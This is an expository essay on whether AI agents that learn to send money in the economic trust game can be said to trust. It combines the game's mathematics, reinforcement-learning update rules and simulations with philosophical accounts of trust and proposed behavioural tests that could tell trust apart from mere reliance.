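# Learned trust in AI agents compared with human trust

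## The trust game, reinforcement learning and the question at issue

Artificial agents can learn by trial and error to send money to a partner who is free to keep it. In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) described this as learning to trust. Their evidence came from simulations of the trust game, a two-player game that economists and neuroscientists use to measure how much people trust strangers. A program with no prior experience of its partner learned to send its whole stake when sending made a profit on average, and nothing otherwise.

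Other researchers have made similar claims. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, simulated agents that play both sides of the game and reported high levels of trust and trustworthiness. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) repeated the finding that trust "emerges naturally" among such learners. Whether "trust" is the right word for what these agents acquire depends a good deal on the details of the game and the learning method.

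### The rules and the standard prediction

In the trust game, two strangers play anonymously as trustor and trustee. The experimenter gives the trustor 10 dollars, and she may send the trustee any amount from 0 to 10. Suppose she sends 5. The experimenter triples it, so the trustee receives 15. He then decides how much to return, and he may keep it all. If he returns 6, the trustor ends with 11, the 5 she kept plus the 6 he returned, and the trustee ends with 9. If she had sent nothing, she would have ended with 10 and he would have ended with nothing.

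Nobandegani and colleagues simulated that version, in which only the trustor starts with money. In the original experiment, as described in *Investment Game*, an entry in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics, both players began with 10 dollars, so the same moves would leave the trustee with 19. The difference matters because when the trustee starts with nothing, a trustor who dislikes inequality has a reason to send money regardless of what she expects to get back. Equal endowments remove most of that reason.

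In symbols, a trustor with endowment T sends a fraction r of it, and the trustee receives KrT, where K is the multiplier (3 in the example). If he returns a fraction α of what he received, the trustor ends with

T(1 − r) + αKrT = T[1 + r(αK − 1)].

Sending therefore leaves her better off only if αK is greater than 1. With a multiplier of 3, the trustee must return more than a third of what he receives. In the example he returned 6 out of 15, or 0.4, so she got back $1.20 for each dollar she sent.

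Standard game theory nonetheless predicts that no money will move. The prediction comes from backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. When the trustee decides, the trustor has already acted, so he gains nothing by returning money. If he cares only about his own money, he keeps all 15. The trustor foresees that sending 5 would leave her with 5, so she keeps her 10. Economists call this pair of plans the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by departing from it at any point the game might reach. Yet both would be better off if she sent 5 and he returned 6.

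The prediction assumes that both players care only about their own earnings, that each knows this of the other, and that they meet only once. In repeated games, players can base their choices on earlier rounds (Krueger, Grafman and McCabe, 2008, *Neural correlates of economic game playing*), so a selfish trustee may return money simply to keep the transfers coming. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* and designed their experiment to exclude such motives, leaving no room for reputation, contracts or punishment. Even so, 30 of their 32 trustors sent something, according to the summary in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*.

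The prediction that a self-interested trustor will send nothing depends on the trustee being selfish too. There is some reason to read a positive transfer in the original experiment as a departure from self-interest, but that reading does not apply to every simulation. If a partner reliably returns 0.4 of whatever he receives, a trustor who cares only about her own balance should send all 10 dollars, because she will finish with 12. Nobandegani and colleagues paired their learner with roughly this kind of trustee, a fixed rule that returns money with a set probability, so a large transfer is in the learner's self-interest when returns are good enough.

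### What the amount sent is taken to measure

Researchers usually treat the trustor's transfer as a measure of trust and the trustee's return as a measure of trustworthiness. *Heterogeneous Motives in the Trust Game* states this convention, and Nobandegani and colleagues follow it when they describe the transfer as "an indication of trust".

In their review *Trust Games and Beyond*, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) trace the rationale for this convention to the conditions that the sociologist James Coleman set for a situation of trust. The trustor acts voluntarily, and time passes between her choice and the trustee's. The trustee can honour or abuse her trust only if she has shown it, and if he abuses it, she ends up worse off than if she had not trusted him. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi add that trusting should also increase the players' combined total, which the multiplier ensures.

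The trust game meets all of these conditions. They concern the order of moves and the payoffs, and none of them, except perhaps the word "voluntary", concerns what goes on inside the trustor. A program can therefore play the trustor's role as well as a person can. Playing that role does not show that the program trusts, just as sending money does not show that a person does. Many philosophers hold that trust involves more than a favourable bet on someone's behaviour.

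### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from the rewards that followed earlier actions. Nobody tells the learner which action is correct. In the trust game the actions are the amounts that the trustor may send, and the reward is the money it holds when the round is over. For each action the learner stores a value estimate, a running figure for the reward that the action tends to bring. After each round it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken, by a rule that Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, give in this form:

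new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate).

The quantity in brackets is the reward prediction error. It is positive when the round went better than expected and negative when it went worse. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate. At a rate of 0.9, the estimate depends almost entirely on the last round or two, while at 0.2 a single outcome continues to affect it for many rounds.

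Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.2 initially estimates that it will finish a round with 10 dollars if it sends 5, and knows that it will also finish with 10 if it sends nothing. It happens to send the 5. The trustee returns 6, so the learner finishes with 11, the prediction error is +1, and the estimate rises to 10.20. In the next round the learner sends 5 again and the trustee keeps everything. The learner finishes with 5, the error is −5.20, and the estimate drops to 9.16.

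A learner that always chose the action with the highest estimate would now stop sending for good, which could well be a mistake. If the trustee in fact returns 6 nine times out of ten, sending 5 brings 10.40 on average, but a learner that has stopped sending will never collect the evidence to correct its estimate. Reinforcement learners therefore need some exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that does not look best, to learn more about it. So an early transfer by such an agent may not reflect any expectation of a return.

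Many learners also have a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. It matters in simulations where agents play repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues reported high levels of trust when their agents gave weight to both accumulated experience (a low learning rate) and future returns (a high discount factor).

### Stored values and predictions about the partner

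The learner in the example is model-free. It stores the results of each action but does not represent why they occurred. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) connects this kind of learning with habit and contrasts it with model-based learning, in which the learner builds a causal model of its surroundings and uses it to plan.

They illustrate the difference with an experiment by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for food and then paired the food with illness while the lever was absent. When the lever was returned, rats with moderate training did not press it, as one would expect if they were using a model that linked the lever to food they no longer wanted. Rats with extensive training kept pressing. Pressing the lever had never led to anything bad, so a stored value for pressing would not have changed.

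The same test works for a trustor. Suppose that after many profitable rounds, a reliable informant warns her that the trustee will keep everything from now on. A model-based player can immediately use the warning to predict that sending would lose money, and stop. A purely model-free player cannot use the warning, because only direct experience changes its stored values. If it estimated 11 dollars for sending 5 and had a learning rate of 0.05, it would have to lose the full 5 four times before the estimate fell below 10.

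*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the two kinds of control as ends of what is probably a spectrum. Stored values take little computation to use, whereas planning takes a lot but adapts quickly. A prediction about a partner also need not involve any view of the partner's mind. In the model in *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry*, the trustor updates one number, the probability that this partner will reciprocate, and multiplies it by the money at stake, a calculation that could also be applied to a slot machine.

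*A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* describes earlier theory-of-mind models of the repeated game, in which the modelled player makes inferences about the partner, allows for a dislike of unequal outcomes, and reasons to some depth about the partner's own reasoning. Such a player's transfer depends on some view of what the trustee wants, whereas a model-free learner can send the same amount without one.

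### One transfer, several explanations

A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is named after. In the trust game, for example, when a trustor sends 5 dollars, it is difficult to tell whether that amount measures trust.

When an investor sends 5 dollars, the experimenter records the same number whatever her reason. She may have trusted the trustee to treat her fairly. She may have been generous, since the multiplier lets her give a stranger 15 dollars at a cost of only 5. She may enjoy gambling, or she may send money out of habit because it has paid off before. She may even have chosen the amount at random, as a learning program sometimes does when it explores.

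Researchers interpret the same transfer in different ways. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* uses it as a measure of social risk-taking, while noting that most studies use it to study social preferences such as generosity. *The determinants of trust*, using representative samples from six OECD countries, found that the returns people expected explained only a small part of the variation in what they sent. This counts against equating the transfer with confidence in the trustee, though Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe a study of students in which expectations explained most of the variation.

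One common way to separate trust from generosity is to have people play a second game in which the recipient cannot return anything. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* treats the difference between a person's transfers in the two games as the amount sent in hope of a return. This accounts for generosity, but not for a taste for risk or an old habit. In artificial agents, generosity is easy to exclude when a program's only reward is its own money, but habit and exploration are harder to exclude because the program learns through them.

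How players understand the game also affects how much they send and return. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Cronk among the Maasai, who use the word *osotua* for a lasting bond in which people give freely to those in genuine need. When Cronk introduced the game as an *osotua* game, trustors sent less and trustees returned less than when he gave it no label. The smaller amounts do not necessarily show less trust, since the players seem to have stopped regarding the transfer as an investment that called for repayment.

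If the transfer measured a general disposition to trust, it should also agree with what people say about themselves, but the evidence for this is mixed. Glaeser and colleagues found that answers to the standard survey question, whether most people can be trusted, did not predict how much trustors sent but did predict how much trustees returned. Studies with representative German and Dutch samples, however, found that survey answers about trust, especially about past trusting behaviour, did predict transfers. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi conclude that the relation between the two measures remains unclear, and suggest that the game may capture a rather specific strategic situation instead of trust in general.

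### Three questions

The claim that artificial agents learn to trust therefore contains more than one claim, and each needs evidence of its own.

A similar average transfer would be weak evidence that an agent's behaviour matches a person's, because many motives can produce it. A better test is whether the same things change the behaviour of both. This means checking whether an agent, like a person, responds differently when a human partner, rather than chance, could cause the loss, or when a previously reliable partner lets it down.

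The question is whether AI agents and humans come to trust through the same mechanism. Krueger and colleagues observe that a player's strategy may have evolved, may come from repeated experience, or may follow from reasoning about the game, and that each route probably places different demands on the brain. Two players could therefore send the same amount in the same circumstances for different reasons. Language models learn largely from human writing, so they may also be reproducing the way people describe trusting choices.

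Does a match with human behaviour show anything about the agent's values? A conference abstract, *AI Agents Learn to Trust*, reports that trust can arise "from pure self interest" and presents the work as a step towards agents whose values are aligned with human values. These two statements are in tension, because if self-interest is enough to produce the transfers, the transfers alone cannot show whether an agent gives any weight to what happens to its partner.

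## What trusting requires beyond relying or being conditioned

Suppose an artificial trustor plays a simplified trust game many times with the same trustee. In each round it either keeps its 10 dollars or sends 5 of them. The experimenter triples the 5, and the trustee returns either 6 dollars or nothing. The agent stores only p, the share of past transfers that the trustee repaid. Sending leaves the agent with an expected 5 + 6p dollars, so it beats keeping when p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. After nine repayments in ten transfers, p is 0.9, so the agent sends.

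Philosophers would disagree about whether this agent trusts the trustee. Under some definitions, the number 0.9 is enough for trust. Others hold that trust depends on why the trustor expects repayment, or how she would react if the trustee let her down, and the agent has nothing that corresponds to either. The learner that Nobandegani and colleagues simulated is similar to this agent, but it uses Thompson sampling, which chooses actions based on random draws from the range of estimates that past experience supports.

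### Conditioned behaviour and reliance

A model-free learner, an even simpler program, could send the same 5 dollars. It stores only how much sending has paid, about 10.40 dollars a round with this trustee, and no estimate of the trustee himself. Its transfers are conditioned behaviour because past rewards made them likely, and they would be just as likely if the money came from a machine.

Suppose the trustee announces that from now on he will return 5.50 dollars instead of 6 whenever he repays. The agent that stores a probability can work out that sending brings 5 + 0.9 × 5.50 = 9.95 dollars and stop sending at once, but the model-free learner cannot use this announcement.

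The agent that stops was relying on the trustee. It acted on an expectation about what he would do, with no view about his motives. People rely on things in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives two examples, relying on the weather not to turn suddenly cold and on a chair not to give way, and notes that many philosophers would not call either trust. Reliance does not require much confidence. The philosopher Richard Holton described it as planning on something happening, a view many others share according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A hiker with only one bridge to cross may plan on its holding while doubting that it will.

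*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, a paper on Holton's view, points out another difference, which is that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. Suppose the experimenter pays the agent a bonus of 1 dollar for every transfer. Sending now brings 6 + 6p dollars, so the agent should send whenever p is above 2/3. The bonus makes it worthwhile to rely on a worse partner without making any partner look better. Similarly, a person might lend her car to a cousin because she is paid to, without trusting him any more than before. The amount sent therefore reflects the payoffs as well as the trustor's attitude to the trustee.

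### Trust as an estimate

Of the accounts under which the agent trusts, the sociologist Diego Gambetta's is the best known. He wrote that to call someone trustworthy is to say that the probability of his doing something beneficial, or at least not harmful, is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation with him". In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Chen (2021) puts accounts of this type in a simple form, in which trust exists if m, the probability that the trustor assigns to the trustee's performing the action, is at least a threshold n. These accounts require nothing else. In the example m is 0.9 and n is 0.83, so the agent trusts.

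The political scientist Russell Hardin also treated trust as a calculation, but required it to rest on a particular reason. The trustor expects the trustee to act well because the trustee has an interest in taking her interests into account, usually because he wants their dealings to continue. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. An estimated 0.9 probability of repayment is consistent with such a trustee, but equally with one who has misread the rules and thinks he must repay. The agent has no information that would distinguish the two, so it doesn't meet Hardin's definition of trust either, even though that definition requires no kindness on either side.

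### Trust as dependence on goodwill

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) drew the distinction between trust and reliance that most later writers have started from. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on her goodwill, rather than on her habits, fear or greed. If someone has poisoned the food on a shop's shelves, customers with nowhere else to go may keep relying on the shop, and may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, long after they have stopped trusting anyone. Baier also recalls that Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

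Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. Like Kant's neighbours, the artificial trustor has noticed a regularity and planned around it. The figure of 0.9 would be the same whether the trustee repaid out of kindness, fear or a fixed routine, so it cannot amount to confidence in his kindness.

Baier writes that a person who trusts shows confidence that others will not use the opportunity to harm her, so trust depends at least partly on the trustor. One could resist the conclusion above by reading Baier's phrase about goodwill to mean that an agent trusts whenever its income depends on the trustee's goodwill, whatever the agent stores. But the agent would then begin or cease to trust whenever the trustee's motives changed, even if nothing in the agent had changed.

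Holton objected that relying on goodwill is not sufficient either, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. He proposed that a person who trusts relies from a "participant stance", treating the other as someone it makes sense to resent for letting her down and to thank for coming through. The artificial trustor counts a default as one more observation, and it could play against a slot machine in the same way.

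The philosopher Karen Jones defines trust as an affective attitude of optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the person will be moved by the thought that the trustor is counting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that such optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another". When a friend is late, someone who trusts her supposes that her train was delayed, while someone who distrusts her supposes that she does not care. The counting agent draws no such inferences, since its rule gives every default the same weight regardless of the partner or the circumstances.

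### Trust as a set of beliefs and a decision

A different objection to the probability account came from research on artificial agents. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) agreed that a trustor ends up with something like a probability, but argued that it has to rest on beliefs about the trustee, so the trustor needs a theory of the trustee's mind. They listed seven beliefs. The trustor believes that the trustee is competent, that he will act, that she needs him or at least does better by depending on him, and that her goal will be achieved as a result. When the trustee has a mind, she also believes that he intends to act, that he will not change his mind, and that he is confident of his own ability.

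Their formula for the degree of trust multiplies the strengths of the main beliefs:

degree of trust = belief in opportunity × belief in ability × belief in performance,

where belief in performance is itself the product of two beliefs, that the trustee intends to act and that he will persist. Imagine two trustees who each repay nine times in ten. One always intends to repay, but the payment system fails in every tenth round, so his figures are 0.9 for opportunity and 1 for everything else. The other has a perfect payment system and decides to keep the money in every tenth round, which puts the 0.9 under intention. Both products come to 0.9, and an agent that stores only the product cannot tell the two men apart.

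Castelfranchi and Falcone give two reasons why the difference matters. A trustor may depend on one of these men and refuse to depend on the other, even when the odds are the same. She would also try to improve the odds differently, by repairing the payment system in one case and working on the trustee's motives in the other. Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, quotes a later statement in which they similarly say that trust implies a prediction, but that the trustor must also base this prediction on qualities internal to the trustee.

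Castelfranchi and Falcone also responded to the economist Oliver Williamson, who wanted to drop the word "trust" from the analysis of commerce because he thought the language of calculated risk already covered everything it describes. They thought he would be right if trust were only subjective probability. This is awkward for anyone who applies Gambetta's account to the artificial trustor, because saying that the agent has learned to trust its partner would then mean the same as saying that it has learned the partner's repayment rate, and the second description is clearer.

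They give learning a larger role in trust than the title suggests. They argue that trust does not come only from reinforcement learning or from updating probabilities through personal experience, since people also reason, observe others, and listen to what people say about someone. But they call personal experience an important source, and they allow in a footnote that rational trust can rest on repeated experience and association without any model of the process. So an agent's expectation is not ruled out as trust merely because the agent learned it through reward.

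### AI as the trustor

Most philosophical writing about trust and AI is about whether people can trust AI systems. Durante distinguishes four pairings, depending on whether the trustor and the trustee are each human or artificial. Philosophers have written less about the two pairings with an artificial trustor, as in this trust game.

Mariarosaria Taddeo's work on "e-trust" covers trust between artificial agents. The trustor is a rational agent with a goal. It assesses a possible partner, weighs gains against drawbacks, delegates the task and then does not supervise it. Taddeo has argued that such trust can exist without social or moral norms. The counting agent nearly fits this description, since it assesses its partner from his record, hands over the money and has no means of supervising him. Taddeo's account is thus similar to Gambetta's, but adds delegation and the absence of supervision.

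Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani began from Holton instead, and found his account hard to extend to artificial agents. They turned to the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's default trust, the largely unreflective expectation that people in a familiar setting will behave as they should. Chen, who also draws on Walker, calls this a normative expectation, meaning that the trustor both predicts that the trustee will repay and holds him to repaying. When the trustee fails to repay, the counting agent records only that the money did not arrive. A program could also represent the requirement to repay, for instance by recording that the trustee has made a commitment and marking the failure as a breach.

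*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had said that people should be able to trust the technology. Ryan sorted accounts of trust into rational, affective and normative ones. AI can satisfy the rational account, in which the trustor only predicts what the trustee will do, but Ryan held that this is a form of reliance because the trustor has no concern with the trustee's motives. By the same reasoning, an AI trustor that predicts whether a person will repay, without considering why, only relies on that person.

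The other half of Ryan's case does not carry over so easily to an AI that trusts a human. Ryan excluded AI as a trustee because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does, but a human trustee has emotions and can be held responsible. Any obstacle must then lie in the AI, in whether it can attribute goodwill or an obligation to the human and whether the human can betray it. When artificial agents play each other, as in the simulations by Zheng and colleagues, Ryan's objections to the trustee apply too.

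Chen catalogued four sceptical positions about trust in AI, three of which also apply when the AI is the trustor. The first, that people merely rely on AI, applies for the reason just given. The second is that AI systems lack intentionality, meaning states that are about something, such as beliefs and intentions. Chen answers that they may have derived intentionality, which they get from the people who design and use them. This answer is weaker for an AI trustor. If the 0.9 is about the trustee only because a programmer meant it to be, a sceptic can say that the programmer is relying on the trustee through the program. The third position, that technology is neutral and only its users have values, supports much the same objection. The fourth, that distrust should be the default where AI reinforces injustice, concerns whether AI deserves trust, not whether it can trust.

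Chen also replies to the sceptics that people are increasingly vulnerable to AI systems, which makes it less plausible that they merely rely on them. He concedes that vulnerability is not enough for trust, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them. When the trustor is an AI, the first question is whether it is vulnerable to anything.

### Five tests

These definitions suggest the following tests, which an experimenter could run on a program or a person. None of the philosophers proposed the tests as a set, and an agent might pass some and fail others.

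One test compares how a trustor treats a person and a random device after learning that each returns 6 dollars with probability 0.9. Treating them differently is evidence that the trustor trusts or distrusts the person, and treating them alike is evidence against this. Gambetta's account gives no reason for a difference, because the probabilities are the same. Baier's and Holton's accounts do, because a person can let the trustor down, while a device can only disappoint. Experimenters use this design with people to look for betrayal aversion, the tendency to demand better odds when a person could cause the loss. The trustor must have had the same history with both partners, because a learner that had happened to meet mean people and generous machines would treat them differently because it had stored different values. Equal treatment is not decisive either, since a calm person might trust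 someone and still accept exactly the odds she would accept from a machine.

An experimenter can also hold the trustee's record constant and vary what the trustor knows about the trustee's motives. Suppose that two trustees have each repaid nine times in ten, one because he wants the trustor to do well and the other because a referee fines him for most defaults. A trustor that is sensitive to motives should give the first man more latitude, perhaps by sending sums so large that the fine would not deter a default, or by paying for fewer checks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who trust must accept that the other has some freedom to act, and sometimes refuse to monitor him out of respect. If only the record affects the agent's choices, that is evidence against trust as Hardin, Baier, Jones, and Castelfranchi and Falcone understand it. Gambetta's and Holton's accounts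 do not require sensitivity to motives, though Holton's leaves room for it. Those who do require it disagree about which motives count. Hardin would accept a trustee who repays to keep future business, whereas Baier would call dependence on that motive alone reliance.

Now suppose the referee abolishes the fine. An agent with an accurate model of why each man repaid should predict, before losing any money, that the second will repay less often. The counting agent still predicts 0.9 for both and learns otherwise only by losing money. This is the test of prediction in new situations, and it follows most directly from Castelfranchi and Falcone's requirement that the trustor have a theory of the trustee's mind. In their terms, a repair to the payment system should raise the forecast for the man whose payments used to fail and leave the other unchanged. An agent that passes has a useful model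 of its partner, but this is less than trust. Baier points out that blackmailers and kidnappers depend on other people's reactions, and they too need to predict them well.

The trustor must also have something of its own at stake. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that only an agent with goals can trust, because an agent without them has nothing to care about. The counting agent receives fewer dollars when the trustee defaults, but it may use those dollars only in a calculation. The evidence of a stake would be better if the money paid for something the agent also pursued in other ways, such as the computing time it needed to finish a task. One would then expect it to economise after a loss, look for other funds, and refuse to risk its last 5 dollars on odds it would otherwise accept. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model includes such a limit, a level of damage that the trustor will not risk however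 unlikely it is. If an experimenter cancelled the agent's losses and only its transfers changed, that would suggest that it had little at stake beyond its score.

The last test is how the counting agent responds to betrayal. After nine repayments in ten rounds, a single default lowers its estimate from 9/10 to 9/11, or about 0.82, just under the 0.83 it needs to send. It stops sending, which an observer could mistake for indignation. But if the agent then watches the trustee repay somebody else twice and counts those repayments, its estimate rises to 11/13, or about 0.85, and it resumes sending as it did before the default.

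To test for a response to betrayal, the experimenter has to produce the same loss in two ways, once through a failure of the payment system and once through the trustee's choice to keep the money. The evidence would be a response that forecasting does not explain, such as paying to punish the trustee when the truster and trustee will never meet again. A larger drop in the estimate of the trustee's reliability after the deliberate default would not be enough, because a deliberate default is better evidence of future defaults than an accident is. De Fine Licht and Brülde (2021), who defend an "accountability view" of trust in *On Defining "Reliance" and "Trust"*, hold that a good definition must explain why people blame someone who breaches their trust but are only disappointed when something they relied on fails.

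The table lists the tests each account seems to require an agent to pass. "Possible" means the account allows the behaviour but does not require it.

| Account | Random device | Motives | New situations | Own stake | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (Gambetta) | no | no | no | a payoff only | no |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Goodwill (Baier) | yes | yes | possible | yes | yes |
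| Participant stance (Holton) | yes | possible | no | yes | yes |
| Affective attitude (Jones) | yes | yes | possible | yes | yes |
| Beliefs and decision (Castelfranchi and Falcone) | possible | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Whether trust needs feeling

Even if an agent passed all five tests, a follower of Jones might still deny that it trusts. If optimism is a feeling, the agent has to feel it. Holton's account seems to require something similar, because resentment and gratitude are emotions, and being ready for them means being able to have them. No behavioural test settles whether an agent has such feelings, because a program could pay to punish a defaulter, reject his excuses and send him an angry message without feeling anything.

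Baier's position is harder to classify. In *Trust and Antitrust* she allows for unconscious trust, which the trustor need not acknowledge even to herself. But in *Trust*, her later Tanner Lectures, she says that trust has a special "feel", which people notice most easily when it has gone, for example on moving from a safe neighbourhood to a tense one. She thought that trust involves belief, feeling and will together, and that it was a mistake to assign it to only one of them. Trust can be unconscious and still have a feel if feelings can go unnoticed. It remains unclear from her account whether something that could never feel anything could trust.

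Part of the affective account can be tested experimentally if the attitude is defined by its effects. The optimism Jones describes changes how the trustor interprets ambiguous evidence. An experimenter could therefore give an agent the same ambiguous report, such as news of a late payment, about a partner it has dealt with successfully for years and about a stranger with an equally good record, and test whether it more readily assumes an innocent explanation for the partner. A positive result would show that the agent has a state with one of the effects of trust. It would not show whether the agent feels anything, which matters to those who think an emotion must be felt but not to those who define emotions entirely by their effects.

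Gambetta's and Hardin's accounts of trust don't require feeling. Castelfranchi and Falcone mention emotional appraisal as a possible basis for a trustor's estimates, but their conditions for trust concern beliefs, goals and the acceptance of risk. Whether a machine can have beliefs is disputed, as Chen's sceptic about intentionality shows, but this dispute is different from the one about consciousness.

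### Habitual trust and the purpose of the concept

Much human trust is habitual, so criteria for trust that are strict enough to exclude artificial agents may exclude it too. People fall asleep on trains among strangers and eat food prepared out of their sight without forming a set of beliefs about the cook. Baier compares trust to air, which people notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted. If a commuter can trust a driver without considering the driver's motives, it seems unfair to require a program to consider the motives of those it trusts.

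The objection succeeds against any criterion that concerns what the trustor is thinking at the time. It is much weaker against the five tests, which concern what the trustor would do if circumstances changed. A commuter may never have thought about her driver's motives or his brakes, but she will react differently if she learns that he has been trying to frighten his passengers than if she learns that the brakes are worn. Her habit was therefore already sensitive to motives. Baier suggests a related condition, that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. The counting agent fails because no information about motives could affect it, not because it lacks conscious thoughts.

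Some human habits will also fail these tests, and that seems right. Kant's neighbours, for example, were only using him to tell the time. Young children are a harder case. A two-year-old surely trusts her parents, but she would do badly at predicting how they would behave under a new system of fines. This is a reason not to treat prediction in new situations as necessary for every kind of trust, despite what Castelfranchi and Falcone's account implies. The child would do better on the other tests, because she has a great deal at stake and cares very much who lets her down.

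A rival approach defines trust as a habit of relying on something without questioning whether it will do what is expected. In this sense, one can trust a rope or the ground. The counting agent would not trust its partner under this definition, because it reassesses the partner after every round. A model-free learner that had stopped exploring and whose learning rate had fallen to zero would fit better. The definition may reasonably describe one kind of dependence, but it ignores the difference between a partner and a piece of equipment, which experiments with random devices are meant to detect.

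Because "trust" has so many definitions, some philosophers ask which concept would best serve a given purpose, rather than which definition is the true one. This approach is known as conceptual engineering. De Fine Licht and Brülde reason similarly, distinguishing theoretical purposes, such as explaining why people cooperate, from practical ones, such as deciding what kind of trust to promote. They list eight conditions for a good definition, including that it fit ordinary usage, be precise, and be easy to apply. These conditions can conflict. For example, Gambetta's account is very precise and easy to apply, but it fits ordinary usage badly because it does not explain why people feel betrayed.

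An engineer who wants to know whether a network of trading programs will keep exchanging goods may need only Gambetta's concept. A broad concept is also practical because anyone who denies that a program can trust must presumably deny that it can distrust, and then needs another word for a program that refuses to deal with a cheat. But calling the counting agent a trustor would not enable it to tell a kind partner from a frightened one. The narrower concepts are more useful for a comparison with human trust, because under the broad one a gambler with a good estimate of a slot machine's odds would count as trusting the machine.

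## Simulated agents that learn to send money

Most of the evidence that machines can learn to trust comes from simulations in which a program plays many rounds of the trust game and learns to favour the choices that earn it more. The simulations differ most in the kind of trustee the program plays against. In the simplest one, the trustee responds with fixed probabilities. In others, the trustee follows a rule that reacts to the trustor or also learns, so the trustor's choices can change how the trustee behaves.

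### The condition for sending everything

Nobandegani and colleagues add uncertainty to the payoff formula for a trustor who sends a fraction r of her endowment T. Their trustee returns a fraction α of what he received only with probability p, and otherwise returns nothing, so her expected payoff is:

T(1 − r) + p × αKrT = T[1 + (αpK − 1)r].

They state their result without proof, but it follows from this formula. If α and p are constants, the payoff is linear in r. If αpK is greater than 1, the payoff rises with r, so the trustor does best to send everything. If αpK is less than 1, the payoff falls with r, so she does best to send nothing. If αpK is exactly 1, her expected payoff is T whatever she sends.

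They also allow the trustee to treat large transfers better than small ones, by setting α = α₀rᵐ and p = p₀rⁿ, where m and n are whole numbers. The expected payoff becomes

T[1 − r + α₀p₀K × r^(m+n+1)].

If m or n is above zero, this curve bends upwards, so it is highest at one of its two ends. Sending nothing leaves the trustor with T, and sending everything leaves her with α₀p₀K × T on average. She should still send everything if α₀p₀K is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1.

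The table shows what a trustor with 10 dollars can expect to end with when α₀p₀K is 1.5. "Linear" means m and n are both 1, and "quadratic" means they are both 2.

| Amount sent | Constant returns | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $5 | $12.50 | $6.88 | $5.47 |
| $8 | $14.00 | $9.68 | $6.92 |
| $9 | $14.50 | $11.94 | $9.86 |
| $10 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |

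With quadratic returns, a trustor who sends 9 dollars loses money on average and one who sends 10 makes a 50% profit. A trustor who began with small amounts and raised them only when they made a profit would never reach 10 dollars.

The result that the trustor should send either everything or nothing depends on the assumption that the trustee never treats large transfers worse than small ones. If he did, the best transfer could lie in between. Suppose he returned two thirds of a very small transfer, but the fraction he returned fell steadily to one third as the transfer approached the full 10 dollars. With a multiplier of 3, the trustor's expected payoff would be T[1 + (1 − r)r], where T is her 10 dollars and r is the fraction she sends. This is highest when she sends half. The theorem of Nobandegani and colleagues covers this case, but their simulations do not include it. *AI Agents Learn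 to Trust* describes agents that "rationally adapt the extent to which they trust", but in the simulated cases it is always best to send everything or nothing.

### How the learner finds the answer

The simulated trustor chooses among eleven fractions of its endowment, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each fraction it counts, starting from zero, how many times the trustee repaid and how many times he did not. In every round the trustor randomly draws a repayment probability for each fraction from a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that becomes narrower as the counts grow. It then calculates how much it would expect to end up with if each drawn probability were correct, and sends the fraction with the highest expected amount. After the trustee repays or fails to repay, it adds one to the matching count for that fraction.

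If the trustee returns everything he received whenever he repays, a transfer of 10 dollars brings back 30. In the first round, the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Sending all 10 dollars scores 30 times the draw and keeping them scores 10, so sending everything beats keeping it whenever the draw is above 1/3, which has a probability of 2/3. If the program sends the money and loses it, low draws become more likely and the probability falls to 4/9. After a few hundred such transfers, the draws lie close to the trustee's true repayment rate. Thompson sampling explores because the draws for a rarely tried option vary widely, so that option occasionally gets the highest score and the program tries it again.

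Nobandegani and colleagues ran ten of these learners for 20,000 rounds in each condition. In the unfavourable condition α₀ and p₀ were both 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75. A learner that sent its 10 dollars got back 15 or nothing, an average of 7.50. In the favourable condition α₀ was 1, which gives 1 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the learner got back 30 or nothing. The researchers ran both conditions with constant, linear and quadratic returns. As the formula predicts, the learners ended up sending nothing in all three unfavourable cases and everything in all three favourable ones.

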